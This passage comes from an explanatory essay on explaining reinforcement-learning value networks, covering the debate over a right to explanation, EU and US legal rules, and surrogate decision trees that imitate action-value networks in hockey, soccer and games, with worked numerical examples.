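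Of the critics Buijsman discusses, Durán and Jongsma state this position most generally. They hold that a doctor is justified in believing a system's result if a reliable process produced it, even if nobody can explain the process. They require more than a good test score. A system that inferred criminality from photographs of faces would fail their standard even if it scored well, because experts know that a face is no guide to criminality. Krishnan similarly argues that investigators can detect discrimination by comparing a system's outcomes across groups. A players' union could test the hockey metric this way by checking whether defenders go on to help their teams more than forwards with the same rating.

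Cordasco and Véliz (2026) direct their objection at the right to contest. To help people defend themselves, an explanation has to be true and they must be able to check it. In some fields, though, people can't state the criteria for a good decision in advance and have to discover them along the way. Cordasco and Véliz argue that insisting on such explanations in these fields makes decisions worse. They conclude that self-advocacy alone can't support a general right to an explanation, although legality, fairness or trust may still call for one in particular cases. Recruiting hockey players looks like one of these fields, because clubs that could already list everything that makes a player valuable would have little use for the network. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, also reject a general right, which they regard as often unnecessary, unfeasible or badly targeted.

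These arguments assume that explanation reduces accuracy. Sometimes it does, but Buijsman cites several empirical studies that found no clear trade-off. His main reply concerns the people who use the systems. In an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, participants judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. They were right 55.5 per cent of the time without help and 53.9 per cent with advice from an AI that was right 86 per cent of the time. When they disagreed with the AI, they kept their own answer in 72 per cent of cases. Dell'Acqua found the opposite problem among 181 professional recruiters assessing 44 job candidates. Those with an AI that was 85 per cent accurate did worse than those with one that was 75 per cent accurate, apparently because they made less effort.

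The experiments show that an accurate system doesn't guarantee good decisions, but they don't show that explanations would fix this. Someone who defends testing can accept the results and ask for trials of the doctor and the system together. Buijsman himself reports that the usual kinds of explanation have made little or no difference in most studies. He thinks this is because they didn't give people any real understanding. He may be right, since in a few studies explanations designed for a particular task did reduce over-reliance. But if every explanation that fails is then said not to have been a proper one, no experiment could count against his view.

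### Does that case carry over to action values?

Lithium earned its place through trials that compared patients who took it with patients who didn't. Whether anything comparable exists for an action value depends on its use:

| Use of the estimate | What would test it | Does the test exist? |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the next goal after a common action | How often the team did score next | Yes, in the match records |
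| Value of an action that players rarely take | The same count for that action | Hardly, because there are too few cases |
| Recommended dose for sepsis | Outcomes when doctors follow the system | Nagendran and colleagues described a first prospective evaluation as under way in 2023 |
| A player's season rating | His true worth | No such list exists |

The case for testing applies fully to common actions in hockey. A manager who wants to know whether a value of 0.511 is right will learn more from having someone count goals than from any explanation of the network.

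Defenders of the AI Clinician can't appeal to the example of lithium until doctors have used the system and somebody has compared the results. That doesn't mean an explanation could replace a trial. For decades surgeons removed as much tissue as possible from women with breast cancer, on the persuasive theory that leaving less tissue would mean fewer recurrences. Trials eventually showed that the theory was false. A doctor can use an explanation to find grounds for refusing an untested recommendation, but a plausible explanation gives her much weaker grounds for following it.

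A season rating raises a different difficulty because people disagree about what it should measure. Liu and Schulte chose the next goal as the reward, but a club might care more about winning close games or developing young players. Testing a rating against outcomes can't settle which of these it should count. This is where players have the strongest claim to an explanation, and one is easy to give, since the club only has to say what it counts and why.

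### What European law requires

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's law on personal data, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision made by software without a human if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The exceptions cover contracts, explicit consent and decisions that legislation authorises. Under the first two exceptions, people can still demand that a human steps in, give their own view and contest the result. Article 15(1)(h) entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". *Explanation and the right to explanation* notes that lawyers disagreed for years about whether the regulation contained a right to an explanation.

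The Court of Justice of the European Union largely settled that question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. That company told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and the score it sent her suggested that her credit was very good. The Court held that Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR gives people in her position a "genuine right to an explanation". The company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data.

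A complex formula fails this standard, and so does a detailed description of every step, because an ordinary person could not understand either. Complexity doesn't excuse a company from explaining. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the woman how far different data about her would have changed the result. If the company claims a trade secret, it has to show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much she may see. Austria could not keep a general rule that trade secrets override the right of access. The national court still has to decide the dispute itself, according to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025).

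By this standard, a club that owed a player an explanation couldn't just send him the network's six million weights or refuse because the network is too complicated. It could instead rerun the network on an altered event. For the forward whose shot had an impact of −0.039, it might report that the same shot from three metres closer would have had an impact of +0.010 (an invented figure). Researchers call this a counterfactual explanation, and Saulières notes that such methods are under-represented in reinforcement learning research. A season rating is harder to explain than a single shot, because it adds up the impacts of all a player's recorded actions and nobody has settled which of them a club would have to vary.

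The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems that it classes as high-risk. Article 13 requires developers to make these systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it properly. Under Article 14, the people who oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, avoid relying on it too much, and override it. Both articles would help coaches and doctors who act on the estimates. Article 86 lets affected people ask the deployer to explain the system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. It applies only if the decision significantly affects them, but, unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it also covers decisions that software didn't make alone.

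Article 86 covers only systems listed in the Act's Annex III. Software that recommends drug doses would normally count as high-risk by another route, as a medical device, so Article 86 would probably not help a sepsis patient. The main high-risk duties have also not yet taken effect. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed systems and 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products such as medical devices. The postponed duties include those in Articles 13 and 14. Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act, which makes its starting date less clear.

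### The American exemption for clinical software

US federal law exempts some software that advises health professionals from medical device regulation. One condition is that the professional can independently review the basis of a recommendation, so that she doesn't have to rely mainly on the software. Under its guidance on the exemption, revised in January 2026, the Food and Drug Administration looks for a plain-language account of how the developers built and validated the algorithm.

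The exemption lets a professional's own review replace the agency's, provided she can check the basis of a recommendation herself. Software that she can't check in this way can still be sold, but it has to meet the requirements for medical devices. The AI Clinician would struggle to qualify for the exemption. Even with the chart that Sivaraman and colleagues provided, one doctor couldn't see why the system favoured fluids over vasopressors. Sepsis can also worsen within hours, which leaves little time for a review.

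### Where a club's player ratings stand

The American exemption concerns health care only, and the European rules would not normally apply to a National Hockey League club that rates its players in North America. A soccer club in the EU is a more likely test case. The GDPR defines profiling to include the automated analysis of somebody's performance at work, and a player rating appears to fit. But Article 22 covers only decisions made solely by automated means, so it doesn't apply if a manager weighs the rating against scouts' reports and then makes up his own mind.

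If a club buys a rating from an outside company, the player may be able to demand an explanation from that company. In *SCHUFA* (2023), the Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision. According to *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects about automated decisions*, a briefing from the law firm Arthur Cox, this applies when a third party "draws strongly" on the score to establish, implement or terminate a contract. A player whom a club turned down largely because of a bought-in rating could therefore argue that the company behind it had made the decision. It is unsettled whether this argument would succeed, because both *SCHUFA* and *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* concerned credit scores.

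The AI Act may help the player more. Its Annex III lists high-risk systems, including those that evaluate job candidates or workers' performance, and professional players are workers. On a plain reading, a club that used ratings to sign or release players would be using a high-risk system, even if a manager made the final choice. Nobody has yet tested that reading on athletes.

A club that had to explain a rating would probably use a surrogate model that imitates the network, since it can't put the network's millions of weights into plain language. Vredenburgh argues that explanations are not too burdensome to provide, partly because developers can build surrogates. Cynthia Rudin, by contrast, argues that developers should use interpretable models from the start when the stakes are high. A surrogate applies its own formulas, even when they give nearly the same numbers as the network. The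 European Court did not have to decide whether describing those formulas would count as explaining the procedure "actually applied", so the club could not be sure that a surrogate would be enough.

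## How does a surrogate tree reproduce a value network's numbers?

To build a readable copy of a value network, developers run many situations through the network, record its outputs and train a simpler model to predict them. The idea goes back to at least 1996, when Craven and Shavlik described how to extract decision trees from trained neural networks. According to Sun and colleagues, Ba and Caruana showed in 2014 that a simple model can predict more accurately when it learns from a complex model's outputs than from the original data.

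One likely reason is that the network's outputs are less noisy than the recorded outcomes. After a shot, the shooter's team either scored next or didn't, so the recorded outcome is 1 or 0. Among 100 similar shots with a true value of 0.5, the fraction where the team scored next will typically be off by about 0.05 through luck alone. The network has already averaged over far more events, so it outputs something close to 0.5 for each of these shots. A simple model trained on those outputs doesn't have to average out the luck again.

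Decision trees are the most common surrogates in reinforcement learning, and Saulières counts 17 works that use them. A tree sorts cases by yes-or-no questions, such as whether a shot came from within 20 metres, until each case reaches an end node, or *leaf*. In an ordinary regression tree, every case in a leaf gets the same number. Suppose the value of a shot falls steadily from 0.60 to 0.40 as the distance grows. An ordinary regression tree needs ten leaves to stay within 0.01 of that line, because each leaf can cover a range of only 0.02. A linear model tree needs only one leaf, because each of its leaves holds a linear formula instead of a single number.

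### Growing a Linear Model U-Tree

Liu and colleagues built what they believed was the first readable copy of an action-value network, the Linear Model U-Tree. They collected the network's values in two ways. In *experience training*, they saved every state and action from the network's training, then ran them all through the finished network. This takes a lot of storage, and an outsider may have only the finished network. In *active play*, a program plays the game, and at each step it picks an action, records the finished network's value for it and carries it out. The program starts with random actions and gradually shifts to the ones with the highest values, so the data cover poor positions as well as good ones.

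The tree then grows batch by batch. Each action has its own tree, so a leaf's formula needs only the features of the state, such as position and speed:

Q(s) = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

Here the x's are the features and the w's are weights. Each new batch of data leads to four steps:

1. Every recorded state goes to the leaf that matches its features.
2. The program adjusts the weights in each leaf to reduce the squared differences between the formula's outputs and the network's values.
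3. If the adjustment barely improves the fit, the program looks for the split that leaves the least variance in the network's values within the new groups. It makes at most one split per leaf in each batch.
4. The new leaves start with the old leaf's weights and adjust them to their own cases, so neighbouring leaves tend to have similar formulas.

The tree can also record how often play moves from one leaf to another and what reward follows. A user could then look up what usually comes after an action, which a single action value doesn't show.

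### A closer match that played worse

Liu and colleagues tested their trees on three games. In Mountain Car, a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. The player loses a point at every step and the game stops after 200 steps, so an average score of −200 means the car never reached the top. In Cart Pole, the player balances a pole on a moving cart. In Flappy Bird, the player steers a bird between pipes and sees only the pixels on the screen.

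For each game, Liu and colleagues measured how far the trees' outputs were from a deep Q-network's. They also had each tree play 100 games, choosing the action with the highest value. Of the other methods, CART puts a constant in each leaf, while M5-MT uses linear formulas, as their own method does. In the table, "error" is root mean squared error (RMSE), and a higher score is better in all three games.

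| Model | Mountain Car error | Mountain Car score | Cart Pole error | Cart Pole score | Flappy Bird error | Flappy Bird score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | – | −126.43 | – | 175.52 | – | 123.42 |
| CART | 0.548 | −157.19 | 34.441 | 100.52 | 0.036 | 79.13 |
| M5-MT | 0.236 | −178.72 | 37.231 | 49.99 | 0.030 | 78.26 |
| Linear Model U-Tree, experience training | 0.944 | −154.57 | 27.404 | 145.80 | 0.043 | 97.62 |
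| Linear Model U-Tree, active play | 1.015 | −149.91 | 43.841 | 147.91 | 0.050 | 103.32 |

On Mountain Car, the M5-MT tree reproduced the network's numbers with a quarter of the Linear Model U-Tree's error, but it needed about 24 more steps per game. In Flappy Bird, M5-MT had the smallest error and again played worse than the Linear Model U-Tree.

Liu and colleagues attribute this to the training data. A network chooses many poor actions early in its training, so the records include many situations that a good player would never be in. CART and M5-MT fit all the records equally. The Linear Model U-Tree learns in batches and is influenced more by the latest records, which come from when the network was playing well. Its copy is therefore better in the situations that come up in good play. This explanation fits the scores, but they didn't test it directly, as they could have done by training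 M5-MT on only the late records.

The error measure may also have contributed. Suppose the network values pushing left at −30.0 and pushing right at −30.4. Researchers call this 0.4 difference between the best and second-best actions the *action gap*. A tree that puts both values 1 point too low still pushes left. A tree that is off by only 0.25, but in opposite directions, gives −30.25 for left and −30.15 for right, so it pushes right.

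A surrogate's ranking of the actions therefore matters more than its average error to someone who wants advice on what to do next. For a player's rating, the accuracy of the numbers themselves matters, because the rating is a sum of them.

On Cart Pole, even the best surrogate scored 84 per cent of what the network did. Mern, Krishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretable Local Tree Surrogate Policies*, describe the loss as significant. Liu and colleagues also tried learning a tree without a network to copy, using an older kind of U-tree from 1998. It did much worse, scoring 20.93 on Cart Pole and never getting the car up the hill. This counts against Rudin's advice to use interpretable models from the start, but only weakly, because it is a single, old method. Puiutta and Veith (2020), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, found that most methods in the field simplify an existing complex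 model, apparently because this is easier than building a simple one that works.

### From games to hockey and soccer

Sun and colleagues judge their surrogate trees only by how closely they match the network, because the trees can't be tested in real games. They used more than seven million recorded events from the 2018–19 National Hockey League season and from ten soccer leagues in 2017–18. They built separate trees for shots and passes in each sport to reproduce both the action value and the impact. Like the network, each tree takes in the current event and up to nine before it.

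A tree trained only on the shots that professionals take has little chance to learn how much worse a shot from far away would be. Sun and colleagues therefore also train it on altered events, such as passes changed to shots, labeled with the network's values for them. They call this *action replacement*.

### One split, worked by hand

The tree starts with all events in one group and splits them by the question that best separates high values from low ones. In a hypothetical example with six soccer shots, three were actually taken as shots, from close range, and the other three were long passes that action replacement turned into shots.

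| Distance to goal | Network's value |
|---|---|
| 10 m | 0.62 |
| 15 m | 0.60 |
| 20 m | 0.58 |
| 60 m | 0.42 |
| 70 m | 0.40 |
| 80 m | 0.38 |

Sun and colleagues score a possible split by how much it reduces the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean:

reduction = variance of all − (share in group 1 × variance of group 1 + share in group 2 × variance of group 2)

The mean of all six values is 0.50 and their variance is 0.01027. Splitting between 20 and 60 metres gives a near group with mean 0.60 and a far group with mean 0.40, each with a variance of 0.00027. The split reduces the variance by 0.01027 − (½ × 0.00027 + ½ × 0.00027) = 0.010.

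Suppose a split by the side of the pitch puts 0.62, 0.58 and 0.42 in one group and the rest in the other. The group means are then 0.54 and 0.46, and the reduction is only 0.0016, so the tree splits on distance.

### Finding the breakpoint among a million values

Trying every possible breakpoint is easy with six shots. Sun and colleagues had about a million passes, and a continuous variable such as the ball's speed can take a different value in almost every one, so recalculating both variances from scratch for each breakpoint would take far too long. Three standard software packages ran out of memory, so Sun and colleagues developed faster methods.

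One of these sorts the events by a variable and goes through them once. A variance equals the average of the squares minus the square of the average, so the program needs to keep only two running sums for each group and never has to go back to earlier events. After the shots from 10 and 15 metres, the sum of the values in the near group is 1.22 and the sum of their squares is 0.7444. Adding the shot from 20 metres raises the sums to 1.80 and 1.0808. The variance is then 1.0808/3 − 0.60² = 0.00027, as before.

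A variant of this method chooses the breakpoint with the largest t-statistic, which is the difference between the two group means divided by the standard error of that difference.

*Iterative segmented regression* fits two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint, uses the fit to work out where the breakpoint should move, and repeats until the breakpoint stops moving. It was the fastest method, and Sun and colleagues recommend it as the default. Their baseline method fits two bell-shaped clusters to the data and puts the breakpoint between them.

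### Pruning

Splitting by variance ignores the formulas that will later go into the leaves. In the example, the split allows two exact formulas, 0.66 − 0.004 × distance for the near shots and 0.54 − 0.002 × distance for the far ones. But the single formula 0.652 − 0.0036 × distance comes within 0.02 of all six values, so the split may not be worth making.

Sun and colleagues therefore prune the finished tree. They add a complexity penalty to the error of two neighbouring leaves and compare the total with that of one merged leaf. Suppose the error is the sum of the squared differences and the penalty is λ for each number in a formula. The total is 0 + 4λ for the two leaves and 0.00052 + 2λ for the merged leaf, so the program merges the two if λ is more than 0.00026.

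Increasing λ or the minimum number of events in each new group, which Sun and colleagues set at 100, gives a smaller tree that matches the network less closely. When they penalized the size of the weights instead of their number, the trees were larger and matched more closely. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) also cuts back trees copied from networks, and measures their readability by the number of leaves.

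### What users can read off the tree

An analyst can see which variables matter most by adding up the variance reductions from all the splits that use each one. For the value of a hockey shot, time remaining comes first (0.059), followed by the puck's position across the rink (0.034), its position along the rink (0.026), and whether the shot was blocked (0.020). Time matters because the chance that either team scores again drops quickly towards the end of the game. For a soccer shot, whether it was blocked comes first (0.015, all from a single split), followed by time remaining (0.007).

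A coach can also follow one branch from the top and read it as a rule. In the tree for hockey shots, the home team's chance of scoring next is higher if it has the puck. It is lower if less than 335 seconds remain. If more time remains, the tree next splits on whether the home team has more players on the ice. In the tree for impact, a blocked shot hurts a team more when it was close to the net, presumably because the team has wasted a better chance. A coach could check that rule against experience.

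The hockey tree's ten most important variables account for 725 splits, so nobody would read the whole tree. But people can spot some faults by reading only part of a tree, and hockey experts who looked at one helped uncover an error in the data.

### Shots that nobody took

Action replacement affects how important a feature appears in the tree. In the worked example, splitting on distance reduced the variance by 0.010. Without the three passes that were changed to shots, the variance of the remaining shots is only 0.00027, so no split could reduce it by more than that. Nearly all of the apparent importance of distance therefore comes from those three passes.

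The values of those shots also have the least evidence behind them. Sun and colleagues describe a network's outputs as weighted averages of nearby data points. For a shot from the neutral zone, the nearby points are passes from the same place and shots from better places. The few players who did shoot from the neutral zone may have had a special reason, such as an empty net. An average of shots that players had good reasons to take could easily be too high. Sun and colleagues expect the altered actions to get low values, which is also plausible but is hard to reconcile with their description of the network.

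They could reply that a surrogate is supposed to copy the network, whether or not the network is right. The altered events carry the network's actual outputs, and a coach who wonders whether a player should have shot instead of passing needs a value for this kind of event. This is a fair defence of the tree as a copy, but it doesn't justify reading the rules as facts about hockey, as Sun and colleagues do when they speak of "insights gained from data analysis". They also report only one error for each tree, so it is unclear how well the trees match the network on altered events.

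### A good match for values, a weaker one for impact

These are the results for iterative segmented regression on events that the trees had not learned from:

| What the tree copies | Error (RMSE) | Error if one always guesses the average | Correlation with the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hockey shots, action value | 0.0144 | 0.1392 | 0.994 |
| Hockey shots, impact | 0.0200 | 0.0569 | 0.936 |
| Hockey passes, action value | 0.0096 | 0.1081 | 0.996 |
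| Hockey passes, impact | 0.0069 | 0.0176 | 0.920 |
| Soccer shots, action value | 0.0051 | 0.1365 | 0.997 |
| Soccer shots, impact | 0.0128 | 0.1189 | 0.994 |
| Soccer passes, action value | 0.0100 | 0.0615 | 0.987 |
| Soccer passes, impact | 0.0058 | 0.0096 | 0.820 |

The trees copy action values very well, but they copy the impact of soccer passes less closely. The error for impact is 0.0058, and passes differ so little in impact that assigning every pass the average would give an error of only 0.0096. The correlation is 0.820, which means that the tree leaves about a third of the variation between passes unexplained.

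Impact is harder to copy because it is the difference between two successive action values. The score and the time remaining barely change from one event to the next, so most of what makes a value high or low cancels out, leaving only a small change. If an analyst subtracted two outputs of the action-value tree, each off by about 0.010 with independent errors, the difference would be off by about 0.014, which is worse than guessing the average impact. Sun and colleagues instead train a separate tree on the impacts, but its output need not equal the difference between the two action values that a user would read off the other tree.

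This weakness matters because ratings are built from impacts, and passes make up much of a midfielder's game. Suppose a midfielder makes 1,000 passes in a season. If the tree's errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the total is off by about 0.0058 × √1,000 ≈ 0.18. But if he often makes the same kind of pass, many of his passes will fall in the same few leaves, and their errors won't cancel. If the tree values his passes 0.003 too low on average, the total is 3 too low. A club that used the tree to explain his rating could then give him reasons for a different rating from the one the network produced.

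### Prototypes instead of branches

Many newer surrogates copy a network's policy rather than its values, but they can still use the values to decide where the copy needs more detail. *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* (Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé, 2026) does this with prototypes, example points that each represent a region of similar states. Each prototype has its own linear formula, and the nearest prototype's formula gives the action for a new state.

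The networks they copied consist of an actor and a critic, and this critic estimates action values. The method begins with 100 episodes of the actor's play and a single prototype, and then repeats these steps:

1. Fit each region's formula to the actions that the actor chose there.
2. In each region, pick out the states that are far from the prototype and run the formula's action for each of them through the critic.
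3. Keep the states where the critic's value is lowest, and sort them into clusters.
4. Make the centre of each cluster a new prototype with its own formula.

In a version of Mountain Car where the player can vary the force, one run ended with just three formulas. In the valley, with x for the car's position and v for its speed, the formula is

force = −1.846x + 39.945v − 1.567

If the car is stationary at x = −0.573, the force is −0.51, a push to the left, away from the goal. If it is moving right at a speed of 0.03, the force is +0.69, a push to the right. High on the left slope, another formula again gives a push to the right, and on the slope towards the goal the car always gets full force. Anyone with a calculator can work out these forces and see that the approach is right, since the car needs a run-up.

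Deproost and colleagues compared their method with a version that places new prototypes at random. The table gives averages over 20 runs:

| Task | Original score | Score, placed by critic | Formulas | Score, placed at random | Formulas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Goal | 15.2 | 13.5 | 3.6 | 13.4 | 6.4 |
| Mountain Car | 93.7 | 90.8 | 5.8 | 91.9 | 14.4 |
| Lunar Lander | 161.8 | 154.8 | 55.9 | 160.8 | 152.0 |
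| Bipedal Walker | 313.0 | 226.0 | 116.7 | 195.1 | 363.8 |

In the three easier tasks, the critic didn't improve the score, but it cut the number of formulas by about half or more. In Bipedal Walker, where a two-legged robot learns to walk, the copy lost more than a quarter of the score even with 117 formulas. Each state in this task also has 24 variables, so it is hard to tell what a prototype stands for.

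In other prototype methods, people choose the examples by hand. *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) automates this choice. Neither approach would directly help a hockey club, because the hockey network doesn't choose actions. The club needs the network's values, which a copied policy doesn't contain.

### Which mistakes matter

A low value from the critic doesn't always mean the copy has made a mistake. A lunar lander about to crash has a low value whatever it does, and adding a formula there won't save it. A better signal would be the difference between the critic's values for the actor's action and the copy's action in the same state.

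*So, Tell Me About Your Policy* (2025) takes a step in this direction by training a linear copy of a policy using the *advantage*, which is how much better an action is than the policy's average result in that state. The copy's mistakes therefore matter a lot when the action it chooses is much worse than the policy's, but little when the two are about equally good.

Bruninx, Verstraeten and colleagues (2026) ran into the same problem in *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control*, where a network decides how much power an offshore wind farm should feed into the Belgian grid. Every 15 minutes, the farm pays or earns money depending on whether its deviation from planned output helped balance the grid. Their surrogate adds up one curve for each variable and one surface for each important pair of variables, so an expert can view each part as a graph.

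In training, they give more weight to decisions that earned more money. They don't use the earnings themselves, because in some situations every controller loses money. Instead, they use the extra profit compared with a simple price rule. They then tested the controllers on six months of data in a simulation:

| Controller | Average cost (€ per MW in each 15 minutes) | Share of variation in the network's actions explained |
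|---|---|---|
| No control | 3.22 | – |
| Simple price rule | 1.47 | – |
| Decision tree with three levels | 0.75 | 45% |
| Curves and surfaces, unedited | 0.36 | 61% |
| Edited by experts | 0.63 | 57% |
| Edited by experts, weighted by profit | 0.58 | 57% |
| Original network | 0.21 | – |

Weighting by profit cut the cost from 0.63 to 0.58, but the match with the network stayed the same, so the measure of fit did not reflect the improvement.

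The experts' edits had a larger effect, raising the cost from 0.36 to 0.63. The experts removed or changed parts of the surrogate that they couldn't have justified to the grid operator. One of these parts would have kept the farm deviating in the same direction just because its forecast had been wrong, whatever the grid needed. Operators may well accept the higher cost in exchange for a rule they can defend, but they would have to run the edited surrogate in place of the network. If they kept the network and used the edited surrogate to explain it, the explanation would leave out the behaviour that the experts objected to.

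Counting how often a copy chooses the same action as the network can also mislead. In *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025), a logistic regression matched the actions of a network that plays Ms. Pac-Man 82.9 per cent of the time and still played badly. A decision tree did well in Road Runner while matching its network only 54.7 per cent of the time. *ReShap* (2026) left out some comparisons in both games because one network's recorded play contained only one action. A copy that always chose this action, whatever was on the screen, would have matched the network every time.

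### Looking ahead from the current state

A surrogate tree that plays on its own will eventually make a mistake and reach a position the network would have avoided. If the training data contain no such positions, one mistake can lead to another. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) therefore has both the network and the tree play during training, so that the tree also learns from the positions it reaches itself. The paper then bases its explanations in ordinary language on the finished tree.

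Mern and colleagues use a different kind of tree, which covers only what can follow from the current state. They simulate the network's policy many times from that state and group the simulations by the actions taken. Each node is an action, with estimates of its value and of the probability of reaching it. Such a tree could distinguish the close-range shot from the long-range shot that had the same value of 0.5, because it would show the different ways play could continue after each. To build one for hockey, a club would need a simulator that can continue a match realistically from any moment. The hockey network can't supply those continuations because it only outputs the chances of the next goal.

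## Does a surrogate that matches the numbers show how the network reached them?

For hockey shots, Sun and colleagues built a tree whose action values have a correlation of 0.994 with the network's. A club can't conclude from this correlation alone that the tree's branches show how the network values a shot. Two models can match in the numbers they output, the action they rank highest, or the way they calculate, and a close match of one kind doesn't guarantee another.

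Suppose a simple network values a shot at 0.65 − 0.005 × distance in metres. In the recorded matches, each shot happens to last a tenth of a second per metre. A surrogate can then match the network's values with the formula 0.65 − 0.05 × duration in seconds.

| Shot | Distance | Duration | Network | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | 10 m | 1 s | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Recorded | 20 m | 2 s | 0.55 | 0.55 |
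| Hypothetical | 10 m | 2 s | 0.60 | 0.55 |

The surrogate fits the recorded shots perfectly. But if a coach asks how much a player would gain by moving from 20 metres to 10 without hurrying, the network estimates 0.05 and the surrogate estimates zero.

A surrogate could also agree with the network on every possible input and still calculate differently. It would still suit the coach, because it would answer all his what-if questions as the network would, but a developer who wants to repair the network needs to know which steps inside it went wrong.

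### When a small error changes the choice

A coach who only wants to know whether a player should shoot or pass needs the surrogate to rank the two actions correctly. Let Q(a) be the network's value for its best action and Q(b) its value for any other action. If the surrogate is off by at most e for every action, its value for a is at least Q(a) − e and its value for b is at most Q(b) + e. The surrogate's value for a is therefore higher by at least

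[Q(a) − e] − [Q(b) + e] = [Q(a) − Q(b)] − 2e

If a surrogate's values are always within e of the network's, the two must agree on the best action whenever the network's action gap, the difference in value between its best and second-best actions, is more than 2e. With a smaller gap, they can disagree. Suppose the network values a shot at 0.512 and a pass at 0.508. A surrogate that puts the shot 0.003 too low and the pass 0.003 too high gives 0.509 and 0.511, so a coach using it would call for the pass. Each of these errors is about a fifth of the typical error of Sun and colleagues' tree for hockey shots.

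The same reasoning gives a limit on the harm. The surrogate can prefer b to a only if Q(b) + e is at least Q(a) − e, so a wrong choice loses at most 2e by the network's values. Here the limit is 0.006 and the actual loss is 0.004, which hardly matters.

This reassurance depends on e being the largest error, but Sun and colleagues report the root mean squared error, which is a kind of average. An average of 0.010 could mean that every value is off by 0.010, or that 99 values in 100 are exact and the other is off by 0.10. In the second case, the surrogate could reverse a gap of almost 0.20. If the large errors come in the last minute of close games, the average would not reveal the errors that a coach would care about most.

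The trees for shots and passes have typical errors of 0.0144 and 0.0096. Even if no error were larger than these, a coach could be sure whether the network rated a shot above a pass only when the trees' values for the two differed by more than 0.024. For comparison, the impact of a hockey pass typically differs from the average for passes by about 0.018. Sun and colleagues don't report how often their trees rank actions in the same order as the network.

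### Weighting states by the cost of a mistake

A surrogate can afford mistakes where all the actions are about equally good. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, used this idea in VIPER, a method that trains a decision tree to choose the same actions as a network. VIPER gives each state a weight equal to the value of the network's chosen action minus the value of the worst action available:

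| Situation | Best action | Second-best | Worst | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet play | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.02 |
| Critical play | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

It then trains the tree in rounds:

1. The network plays, and the program records each state with the network's action.
2. The program draws training examples from the records in proportion to their weights, so the critical play above comes up 25 times as often as the quiet one.
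3. An ordinary tree-building algorithm fits a decision tree to these examples.
4. The new tree plays. The program labels the states it reaches with the action that the network would have taken, adds them to the records and returns to step 2.

After the last round, VIPER keeps the tree that did best in tests.

Bastani and colleagues prove that the reward a copy loses is the sum of the losses from each action on its path, measured by the network's values. The number of disagreements with the network can therefore be a poor guide to the reward lost. Their example is a corridor with the player in the middle. With numbers chosen for convenience, a prize of 30 lies eight steps to the left and one step down, and a prize of 29.5 lies at the right-hand end. The network heads for the 30. A copy that always moves left agrees with the network in nine of its ten moves but misses the turn and wins nothing.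 A copy that always moves right wins 29.5, despite disagreeing with the network in nine of its ten moves.

On the video game Pong, weighting made the trees much smaller. VIPER needed 769 nodes for a perfect score of 21, while DAgger, a similar method without the weights, needed 7,967. For a score of 20, VIPER needed 127 nodes and DAgger needed 3,459.

A weakness of the weights is that they depend on the worst possible action, even if no sensible copy would choose it. For example, a hockey player near his own net can always shoot into it, so every such state would get a large weight, even when the real decision was easy.

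VIPER's tree and the Pong network both play perfectly, but they can't be calculating in the same way because they start from different inputs. The network works from the images on the screen, while the tree works from seven numbers, such as the position and speed of the ball.

In a simplified version of Pong, a tree with 31 nodes played perfectly in tests, as did the network it copied. Bastani and colleagues then used a program to search all permitted starting positions for one where the tree loses. It found one near the edge of the screen, where the paddle moves back and forth and can miss the ball. The network didn't make that mistake, so anyone who had studied the tree to learn about the network would have wrongly reported it as the network's fault.

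### A tree with at least 726 leaves

Even a faithful tree may be too large to read. The hockey tree for shot values has 725 splits on the ten leading variables, and each split adds a leaf, so the tree has at least 726 leaves. Reaching some of them takes at least ten yes-or-no questions, because nine can separate only 512 groups. Each leaf also has its own formula, which can use data from ten events.

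Sun and colleagues print the first four layers of the hockey tree for impact, but only fragments of the tree for action values. Four layers contain at most 15 nodes, while the whole action-value tree has at least 1,451.

An analyst can explain a single shot without reading the whole tree. They answer ten or so questions, arrive at a leaf and read one formula, although a formula with dozens of terms is not easy to read. This doesn't work for general rules, which people usually take from the top of the tree, because the top shows averages over hundreds of leaves that may differ. Time remaining appears in 248 splits, so its effect probably depends on many other things.

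A builder can also prune the tree further, but it will then match the network's numbers less closely. The problem is smaller in soccer, where the ten leading variables account for only 125 splits.

Part of a tree can help people find a data error even if the tree doesn't calculate as the network does. An early hockey tree split repeatedly on the duration of events, which seemed wrong to the hockey experts who saw it. Sun and colleagues traced this to a data-processing error that had leaked information into the duration variable and made it correlate strongly with the action values. To be useful here, the tree only had to show people which variable to check in the data.

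### Equally good trees with different branches

Sun and colleagues acknowledge that small changes in the training data can change a tree so much that people usually average many trees rather than rely on one. Mern and colleagues similarly warn that surrogates built with some randomness may not represent the same policy consistently.

One cause is that different variables often carry the same information. The hockey tree has 248 splits on the time remaining at the shot and 9 on the time remaining at the event before it, although the two times usually differ by only seconds. The soccer tree has 31 splits on the distance to the goal and 28 on the ball's position along the pitch. With slightly different training data, a tree could use one variable where it now uses the other and match the network just as well.

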